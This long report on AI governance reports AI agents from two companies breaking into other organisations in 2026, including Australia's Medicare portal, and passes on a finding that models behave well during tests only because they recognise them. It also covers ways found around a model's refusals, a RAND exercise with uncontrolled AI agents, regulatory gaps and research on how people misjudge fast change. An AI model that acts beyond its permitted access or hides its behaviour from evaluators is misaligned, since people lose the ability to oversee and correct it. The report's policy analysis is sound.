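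European law already requires companies to report serious incidents, but Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall view despite having received such reports. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. Months after the first incidents became public, she was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been and which had happened in Europe.

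Even for AI companies, it is expensive to check whether agents have done things nobody intended. By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of records for such cases, which it said cost more than US$500,000 a day. It had notified over 100 organisations around the world. Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and reported no Australian cases. A government could not easily repeat either search because it lacks the records and computing power.

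Many governments have set up their own bodies to test AI models. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. Its staff examine leading models, often before release, and publish some of their findings. In 2025 they found several ways around GPT-5's refusals to help with dangerous requests, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for an Australian report on AI law. The institute's work, including its estimate of how fast AI is improving at cyber attacks, shows that a state can build expertise in a few years, but this work depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

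Australia has much less capacity. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the government gave its AI Safety Institute A$30 million and an advisory role with no legal powers. That sum would pay for about six weeks of OpenAI's search through its records. The institute's first publication was about the risks of AI agents that interact across organisations, and GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered it on 12 August. An agent had entered the Medicare portal eight weeks earlier, and the government did not yet know. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

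More money would help, but testing has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. It also reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests. Testing shortly before release is also too late to catch accidents like the Medicare one, which happened while OpenAI was still developing the agent. To catch those, inspectors would have to see what happens inside the company during training.

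### Powers to act

| Where | What the law provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| European Union | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Since 2 August 2026 |
| European Union | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, with fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million | Since 2 December 2026 |
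| New York | Duties similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Audits of developers | From 2028 |
| Australia | A regulator, mandatory incident reports and penalties | Bill due in 2027 |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. The Commission acquired them on 2 August, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It asked both companies for information in October and sent further questions on 6 November. Late in the year, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings, possibly not until January. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information. If it waits until January, six months will have passed since the disclosures.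 If the length of job that AI can do doubles every four months, it will have almost tripled in that time.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to these cases. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and these agents were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply to the testing itself, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the European market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes this as a broad interpretation that is likely to lead to legal disputes. The Act also exempts research, although Bloomberg's sources think the companies may still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal work. The question matters well beyond these two companies, because a law that applies only once a model is on sale would not cover what an agent does before then.

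California had the same problem with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law mostly addresses catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An intrusion that injures nobody falls far short of that, and SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who called the veto a mistake.

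On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, neither of which depends on a law about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. The lawsuit gives some support to the view that existing institutions can cope, since a prosecutor can use a flexible old statute to act on harms that the new one missed. But the case took four months to file, and a court will need much longer to decide it. Bonta's office said that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so even with a subpoena the office did not know how many such attacks there had been.

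Australia had less success with its existing law. Its federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Experts had warned of such gaps ten months before the intrusion, in the report that EIN Presswire publicised in August 2025. For that report, 64 specialists in AI and public policy compared Australian law with five threats from AI, and the vast majority found the law inadequate for all five. Greg Sadler, the lead author, said the aviation and medicines regulators could handle AI in their own fields but that nobody was in charge of the broader dangers. The government later chose to rely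 on existing laws anyway, but has since changed its mind.

No authority is known to have fined a company over the incidents of 2026, partly because the powers are new and investigations should take time. A better sign of weak oversight is that companies still hold much of the information and have much of the say over whether to share it.

There is a case for moving slowly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because companies design and disclose their own safety practices, officials check the companies' claims, and later laws can draw on what the officials learn. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works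 by staying narrow* makes a similar case, praising the law for building its rules around demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks.

This only works if the evidence arrives, and SB 53 is weak at collecting it. The law is meant to gather information about dangerous AI, but it did not cover one of the most informative incidents of its first year. Few people will see the information it does gather, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates its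 own development.

To make good decisions about AI, governments need informed people as well as powers. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. If they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed and 30% said they would. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions within the next few years, although local governments run schools and emergency services. The survey is old and covers no state or federal officials. In Australia, the professional body for technology workers raised a similar concern about the planned regulator, asking where the government would find people competent to test models and investigate accidents.

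### Rehearsing an emergency

The Medicare intrusion did little damage, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a government could recover from a serious one. Australia had a small test in October, when security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Officials took several government websites offline and patched them urgently. The response went reasonably well, but officials were not dealing with flaws found by attackers.

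In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two exercises in which officials and companies talked through an imagined security incident involving AI. It used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on what companies should tell the agency during an incident and what the agency would do with the information. Sharing is voluntary, so the playbook has the same weakness seen in the Medicare case.

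RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior American national security officials during a large cyber attack. They did not know who was behind it, and the culprits turned out to be AI agents that nobody controlled. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they held responsible. A government can threaten or punish a hostile state, but threats are no use against a program that may be running on computers in several countries. RAND concluded that the government needs the ability to analyse such an attack quickly, sturdier infrastructure, and plans agreed in advance.

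Events in 2026 suggest that the emphasis on identifying the attacker is sound. Australia knew who had entered the Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it. A criminal group or a hostile government would not have reported itself, and if an agent had escaped from its developer, there might have been no one to report it.

An exercise is weak evidence of how officials would behave in a real crisis, because it lasts hours rather than weeks, no hospital actually loses power, and the designers decide what goes wrong. It is much better at revealing that a plan, a legal power or a telephone number is missing. California seems to have noticed such a gap, since the recommendations for AI legislation it published on 18 November include ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

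### Can anyone measure preparedness in advance?

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, both had some of the highest reported death tolls from COVID-19 among rich countries.

Early studies concluded that the scores were of little use as predictions. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey et al., 2020) compared members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and found that higher scores were not associated with better responses to the pandemic. Critics took this as proof that the index measured laboratories and plans but overlooked leadership and public trust.

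But reported deaths are a poor measure of how well a country did, because they are biased against well-prepared countries. A country with good laboratories counts more of its COVID-19 deaths than one that hardly tests. Rich countries, which tend to score well on preparedness, also have older populations, and the disease was far deadlier for the old.

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (2023), Ledesma and colleagues compared countries' scores with their excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. This measure includes people who died without being tested. They also adjusted for each country's mix of ages. After these corrections, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. The index had therefore contained real information, but a country could still do much worse than its score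 suggested, as the United States did.

A 2016 exercise called Cygnus gave the UK a better warning than the index did. The government rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that its plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe one. Three years later, the index still ranked the UK second in the world. Both findings can be true, because a country can be better prepared than nearly all others and still not be prepared enough.

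Most AI readiness indexes measure readiness to adopt or develop AI, rather than readiness for the changes it may bring. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) compares the main ones. The consultancy Oxford Insights scores 188 countries on how able their governments are to use AI. The International Monetary Fund scores 174 on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and regulation. The technology company Cisco surveys business leaders about their firms' progress in adopting AI, and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranks 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment. Rost's own index measures how ready countries are for the possibility that AI systems will one day be able to suffer. None of the 31 places it covers scores more than 49 out of 100, but language models helped to produce the scores, and Rost calls the results preliminary.

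A country that is good at adopting AI may have skilled officials and modern computer systems, which would help in an emergency. It may also depend more on AI and have more services online for an agent to break into. A high score on these indexes could therefore indicate more safety or more exposure, and researchers cannot tell which without outcomes from an AI disaster, which has not yet happened. Ledesma and colleagues could correct the verdict on the health index only because a pandemic had happened.

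Surveying experts is a way to assess preparedness without waiting for a disaster, but the answers are vague. In 2022, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed almost 2,200 people who had published on AI. They reported in The Conversation that 90.3% expected AI to have unintended consequences and 75.9% did not think society was prepared for its potential effects. Worry about preparedness was therefore common among AI researchers before the incidents and most of the laws described above, but the survey doesn't show what they thought was missing. Someone worried about biased hiring software could give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. Respondents may also know little about how public institutions, such as health ministries, work.

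Small incidents might provide a more useful measure of preparedness. For each one, an investigator could record how long the company took to notice it and to tell those affected, and how long the authorities took to respond. The Medicare case provides the first few numbers, and the New South Wales case suggests that companies can improve on them within weeks. Hospitals and airlines learn from near misses similarly. But the figures would make everyone look better prepared than they are if they included only the incidents that somebody had found and chosen to report.

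## Why do people misjudge fast and unfamiliar change?

People predict the future using mental models, simplified pictures of how things work. A model that works well for house prices or the weather can fail badly for something that grows quickly or has no precedent. In Our World in Data, Max Roser gives three reasons people find it hard to take transformative AI seriously: they underestimate how fast technology can change the world, they first met the idea of human-like machines in films, and they struggle to picture a future very different from the present.

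Roser offers these as observations and cites no experiments for them. Psychologists have tested the first fairly thoroughly, though with pollution, money and disease rather than AI. There is much less evidence for the other two.

### Guessing where a curve will go

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In the best-known experiment, from 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five consecutive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked some participants to guess, without calculating, what the index would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000 if the growth continues. Teichman and Zamir report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022) that 90% of participants gave less than half the right answer, and two thirds gave less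 than a tenth of it.

The errors follow a pattern. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe it with a simple model. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

Here b is the true growth rate, β is the share of that rate that a person takes into account, and α is a constant that varies from person to person. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1. Setting α at 1 for simplicity gives these guesses:

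| Years ahead | If growth continues | Guess from numbers | Guess from a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 181 | 154 |
| 3 | 2,981 | 270 | 167 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 403 | 181 |

Someone reading the graph would expect pollution to rise by about a fifth in five years, but the trend implies an almost 150-fold rise.

More information does not necessarily help people predict exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). In Schonger and Sele's *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), even highly educated participants who knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it. They also vastly underestimated how much difference slowing growth makes. Something that grows by 20% a day increases 237-fold in 30 days, but halving the rate to 10% reduces that to 17-fold. Participants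 did somewhat better when they saw growth as a doubling time rather than as a percentage.

Other ways of presenting the numbers help more. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series, so that it fell from 22,026 to 403 over five years and the correct value five years later was 3. About a quarter of the students they tested extended such series accurately, and the typical student accounted for more than half of the true rate. Most of the change in a falling series has already happened by the time people see it, and the series cannot drop below zero. Population growth, for example, can be presented as shrinking land per person. Logarithmic charts, on which each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, can help too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people underestimated growth most on ordinary charts, while some of their predictions on logarithmic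 charts came close to the correct value.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers went on citing it for decades without checking. Its percentages are therefore best treated as rough. But other researchers have since found the same bias with different people and different questions.

### Whether better arithmetic changes opinions

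The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test whether the bias affects what people want governments to do. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which means they imagined something close to a straight line. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, although their guesses for the early days were higher. They thought the number of cases was rising slowly, not that it was low.

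In the second study, half the participants were told, in three sentences, that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time, but half had to estimate the number of cases 15 days ahead in five three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go. In both studies, the group that received help also supported social distancing more.

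Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020. The students showed the bias even though they had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard politicians talk about exponential growth for months. Working in steps raised their estimates by 142% and increased their support for limits on social contact. It made no clear difference to support for closing restaurants, wearing masks or teaching partly online, though with so few students a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10–15% of participants had answered carelessly, which would have pushed the estimates up.

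Together the two papers give decent evidence that correcting people's arithmetic can shift their opinions a little. The American result on support was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so, and the German one held for only one policy out of four. Both papers measured support immediately after the correction, so we don't know whether the change lasted a week or whether anyone stayed at home because of it. Of the four steps of taking something seriously, the correction helped with believing that the change was large. The evidence on ranking is weaker, and there is none on acting.

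### Getting used to unusual things

People can also misjudge change by comparing the present with the wrong point in the past. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baseline" to describe how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so overlooked earlier losses.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people come to see unusual temperatures as normal, in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts to see when Americans remarked on unusual temperatures. People stopped commenting on a temperature once it had occurred repeatedly, and they seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. The language of their posts suggested that they had not adapted,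 since extreme temperatures still seemed to make them just as unhappy.

The way data are presented also affects how people judge change. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues compared two ways to show the same warming. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. The likely reason is that a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looks like a sudden break, even when the warming behind it is gradual. The lake data therefore counter people's tendency to underestimate gradual warming, but partly by giving the false impression that it happened suddenly.

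News about AI contains both kinds of data. A rising test score is like the temperature graph, and a report that an AI has won a gold medal is like the lake. The medal is easier to notice, but it may make steady progress look like a sudden leap. People may then expect either another leap soon or nothing more for years.

Shifting baselines probably hide AI progress less than they hide warming. The climate changes little in five years, so comparing today with five years ago misses most of the trend. AI has changed so much in five years that the same comparison would miss very little. People would overlook AI progress this way only if their idea of normal shifted within months, which is possible for someone who uses a new model every few weeks. A more ordinary problem is that many people have no recent baseline at all. Everyone experiences the weather, but only people who try hard tasks with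 AI will find out that it can now do them.

### A growth rate that cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky also works out how long the economy could keep growing at the pace people are used to. At 2% a year, an economy doubles roughly every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since at 1% a year the economy would reach the same size in about 16,000 years. According to Cold Takes' summary of the series, the galaxy has too few atoms to sustain today's growth for another 10,000 years.

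Economic output is measured by what people will pay, and a better medicine need not contain more atoms than a worse one, so the limit could be a good deal higher. But to keep growing forever, an economy would need to get ever more value out of each atom, and it is hard to see how one atom could provide as much value as several world economies.

So the present growth rate must be temporary, but that implies almost nothing about this century. The arithmetic is equally consistent with growth speeding up until it reaches some limit, fading gradually, or ending in a collapse. It even allows another thousand years at 2%, which would make the economy about 400 million times bigger and still leave it far below Karnofsky's ceiling. The calculation is useful against the assumption that steady growth is the default and only departures from it need explaining. Expecting the next fifty years to resemble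 the last fifty is also a forecast, and it needs evidence like any other.

### Ideas from the cinema

Roser's second reason is that people first came across thinking machines in fiction. He compares their reaction to how they would feel if asked to prepare for vampires or zombies. Karnofsky admits that his own thesis has a "wacky, sci-fi feel".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to demand stronger regulation of AI, and they worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes have made the subject feel like a superhero film. But they accept that films have given people a way to imagine losing control of AI at all. They say *The Day After* (1983), a film about nuclear war, made people take the danger more seriously. They think it worked because two cities had already suffered nuclear attacks and millions of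 people could remember the bombing of the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster.

None of this shows how much films influence people's views of AI. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the views of people who associate AI with films and people who don't, or remind a random half of participants of *The Terminator* before asking them all what they think. An appearance in fiction is very weak evidence of whether a technology will ever exist. Jules Verne wrote about submarines and a voyage to the Moon, which both became real, but nobody has built the time machine H. G. Wells wrote about.

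Films may do more harm by teaching people to watch for the wrong danger. Roser stresses that the main worry is a system that pursues the goal people gave it and causes damage they did not foresee, not a machine that becomes self-aware and turns evil. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was researching public medical spending. A person expecting a hostile robot could read about that case and see no connection with AI risk.

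Roser's third reason is that a very different future is hard to picture, which also makes it hard to describe. The term "human-level AI" is easy to grasp because everyone knows what a human can do, but it is misleading because computers have far larger memories than people and also fail in ways that no person would. His 2022 example of such a failure is an AI-generated photograph of a horse with five legs. Image generators have improved greatly since then, so anyone who still judges AI by that image will underestimate it.

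The term "transformative AI" avoids comparing AI with humans but gives people nothing to picture. A writer can add details, such as which jobs disappear and who ends up in charge, but each detail is another assumption. Roser concedes that any specific story about a world with human-level AI tends to sound "contrived, bizarre, or even silly". An honest writer may have to choose between an abstract claim that readers forget and a vivid one they find ridiculous.

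### Experts err too, in both directions

Knowing a field well doesn't prevent these mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction) how AI would perform on several tests over the following years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with the results. The experts had given AI a 21.4% chance of doing as well as it did by mid-2025 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had put the chance of that at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

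A single surprise proves little, because things with an 8.6% chance do happen. But both groups' forecasts were also too low on two other tests, one covering many academic subjects and one on understanding long texts. The four results aren't independent, since better language models improved all of them, but they are still good evidence that informed people underestimated progress on tests in this period. The superforecasters may have done worse because they usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works very well in most fields but poorly when the pace of progress is changing.

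Experts have also overestimated how fast change would come. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and struggle to hire enough of them.

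Hinton's forecast was wrong mostly about work and institutions, whereas the 2022 forecasts were wrong about what AI could do on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and adoption helps explain the difference. People can underestimate the technology while overestimating how soon it will change a profession, and correcting only the first error would make their forecasts of everyday life worse. However, a few examples are not enough to show that this is the usual pattern.

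### When doubt is reasonable

People who doubt that life is about to change completely have usually been right. For example, airliners got much faster for half a century, but today's fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde made its last flight in 2003. Someone who extended the trend in 1965 would have expected today's airliners to be much faster than they are.

Most exponential growth levels off. Teichman and Zamir note that a virus runs short of people to infect, so the curve bends into an S shape. Schonger and Sele likewise say that a curve with an upper limit may suit long-run forecasts better than an exponential one. In the pollution experiment, a participant who answered 400 may have misunderstood exponential growth, or may have doubted that pollution would go on almost tripling every year, which isn't a bias.

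The pandemic studies have the same difficulty. Jäckle and Ettensperger told their students that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 three days later, and asked them to estimate the number on 9 April. If infections had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 1.6 million. The actual count that day was under half a million. A student who guessed 500,000 would have looked badly biased in the experiment, even though the guess was nearly right. Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, so the extrapolation was still useful as a warning of what would happen if nobody acted, although it was a poor prediction.

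Knowing that a curve will eventually flatten doesn't help much, because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. A person who assumed in early 2023 that AI progress was about to level off would have missed a roughly 200-fold rise in METR's time horizon over the next three years. Someone who doubts every predicted transformation will usually be right, but will be wrong about the few that matter most. The more sensible question is what would slow AI progress, and how soon. Candidates include the cost of chips, the supply of electricity and the time that experiments take.

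### How far the findings carry over to AI

Exponential growth bias probably affects how people judge AI, because researchers have found it with abstract numbers, weeds spreading on a pond, debts and infections. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and argue that the bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them. That is plausible, but the experiments they cite for the bias were not about AI. People might reject such a scenario because they misjudge the growth, or because they understand it but don't believe it will continue.

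There are also good reasons to expect AI to differ from the pandemic, when everyone could see one daily count of cases that bore directly on their own safety. Lammers and colleagues suspect that this is why their short corrections worked when earlier attempts to fix the bias had mostly failed. AI has no such count. Time horizons, test scores and company revenue grow at different rates, and none of them translates directly into lost jobs or dangerous accidents. Most people have never seen a chart of any of these measures, so they can hardly be projecting one incorrectly. The bias may matter more for ministers, investors and journalists, who do see the charts.

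Experience might reduce the problem. Lammers and colleagues describe earlier research in Israel, where people had lived through very high inflation in the early 1980s and were more receptive to information that corrected the bias. A few more years of fast AI progress could have a similar effect, or people might get used to each advance too quickly to learn from it.

No published experiment seems to have tested any of this directly by asking people to extend a record of AI progress. Researchers have told people different arrival dates for AI to see whether their attitudes changed, but this doesn't test how people make their own forecasts. A direct test would be cheap to run. Researchers could show people METR's results up to some past date, give a random half of them the doubling time, ask everyone to predict the following year's results, and then ask what they think governments should do.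 Because those results would already be known, researchers could score the predictions against them, and a participant who expected the curve to flatten would count as wrong only if it had kept rising.

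## Does everyday news keep long-run change out of view?

At the end of *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky asks readers to look past the "daily torrent of tangible, relatable news" and think about weirder matters, which he expects to look like this era's real headlines billions of years from now. He doesn't explain how the news keeps people from thinking about them. Journalists may pass over slow changes, other stories may take up the space, or audiences may lose interest.

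### Why slow change seldom makes the front page

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the peace researchers Galtung and Ruge compared the world to an enormous set of radio stations that never stop broadcasting. Nobody can listen to them all, so what people hear depends on which signals are easiest to pick up. Galtung and Ruge listed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news.

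An event suits a daily newspaper if it begins and ends between two issues, as a murder usually does. Building a dam takes years and goes unnoticed, but its inauguration is news. Events are also more likely to be reported if they are big, clear in meaning, culturally close to the audience, unexpected and bad, and if they involve powerful countries or people. Galtung and Ruge thought bad news did well partly because bad events often happen faster than good ones, as a house takes far longer to build than to burn down. Journalists also prefer events they can attribute to particular people, who are easier to interview and photograph than a social trend.

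An accident involving AI does much better on these factors than a steady rise in what AI can do:

| Factor | An AI agent breaks into a government website | AI's abilities double every few months |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Over within hours or days | Visible only over months |
| Clear meaning | Something went wrong | Depends on how researchers measure ability |
| Surprise | Few people expected it | Each result is close to what the trend predicts |
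| Particular people | Ministers and executives have to explain it | Nobody in particular did it |
| Bad consequences | An identifiable victim | Good or bad, depending on the use |

Galtung and Ruge reached their list mostly by reasoning, without observing journalists at work. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) looked at what ten British newspapers printed in a week of November 2014, and at the stories people shared most on social media that year. Their revised list has fifteen values, including conflict, exclusivity, striking pictures and "shareability". It has no equivalent of timing, but it includes magnitude, which covers a story's potential impact, so an article about AI's long-run effects could qualify. That article would still compete with stories that also have several of the other values. Printed stories also don't show what editors turned down.

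The most shared story on Facebook was a set of photographs of frozen lighthouses in Michigan. One of the most shared on Twitter was a graphic showing how many Palestinian children Israeli forces had killed over a period of time. Harcup and O'Neill take the graphic as support for the idea that data can become popular in graphic form without a new event to prompt the story. So a trend can reach many people if it is illustrated well.

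Fetzer and Garg (2025) provide larger-scale evidence that the type of event matters. They used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to study how the media cover natural disasters abroad. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got much more attention than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, which matter more for understanding climate change. The low attention to droughts fits the timing factor, but a flood can be as sudden as a wildfire, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

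### What happens when a bigger story comes along

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for help.

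A difference between two storms could be due to chance, but in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, so comparing disasters that made the news with ones that did not wouldn't isolate the effect of coverage on relief. They needed something that changes the amount of coverage but is unrelated to how much help the victims need.

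Two such things were the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes evening bulletins spent on their top three stories. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, the top three stories took up an average of sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme, the most that year.

Of the disasters studied, television covered about 10%, and American relief went to about 20%. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 percentage points and that of relief by about 6. When the top three news stories took 2.4 minutes longer than usual, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and that of relief by 3. According to Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a disaster at the busiest time for news needed six times as many casualties as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief.

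News coverage affects relief more for some disasters than for others. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think it raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points, because huge disasters get help anyway and many small ones never do. For disasters that make the news only on a quiet day, they estimate an increase of about 70 points, though this figure is very uncertain and the true effect could be as low as 20.

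A busy news day might also distract the officials themselves, in which case television would not be the cause. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by dropping the third of each year when news pressure was highest, and the effect remained. During the Olympics, relief fell by more than coverage did, which makes the effect slightly too large for their explanation, but the estimates are so imprecise that this may well be chance. This is still the best evidence that competing news changes what a government does, because the timing of the Olympics doesn't depend on when disasters happen abroad.

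The study's finding applies to AI only in part. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 almost at once, whereas preparing for AI takes laws, staff and years. A few busy news weeks that would prevent a quick decision might not prevent a slow one, but a slow decision might also never be urgent enough on any particular day. The study's comparison of disasters is discouraging for slow problems, because a drought would have to kill 40,000 people for each person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

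More encouragingly, Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered a similar one on another continent, the reverse of the "disaster fatigue" they had looked for. Covering one story about AI may likewise make networks more likely to cover another, at least for a few days.

### How interest fades

Over longer periods, boredom may matter more. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention to most big domestic problems goes through five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

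In the first stage, the problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hardly notices. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, who also become confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. The third stage begins as people realise that a solution would require money and also sacrifices by people who benefit from the way things are, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. In the fourth, some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored, while a newer issue is usually entering its second stage. In the fifth, the problem gets less attention than it did at its peak but more than it did at first, partly because the agencies and programmes set up when interest was highest tend to survive.

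Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle, generally those that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well so far, since the incidents of 2026 hurt few people and many find the technology useful. It fits the third less well, because new models and new accidents keep the subject interesting. If AI caused mass unemployment, it would no longer fit the first condition either, and the people suffering from it would not lose interest.

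The issue-attention cycle would be especially bad for dealing with AI's dangers. Downs noted that conditions are usually far worse before the public becomes interested in a problem than afterwards, so attention tends to come after the worst is over. If the dangers of AI grow with its abilities, the worst is still to come, and could arrive when public interest is fading or has moved on.

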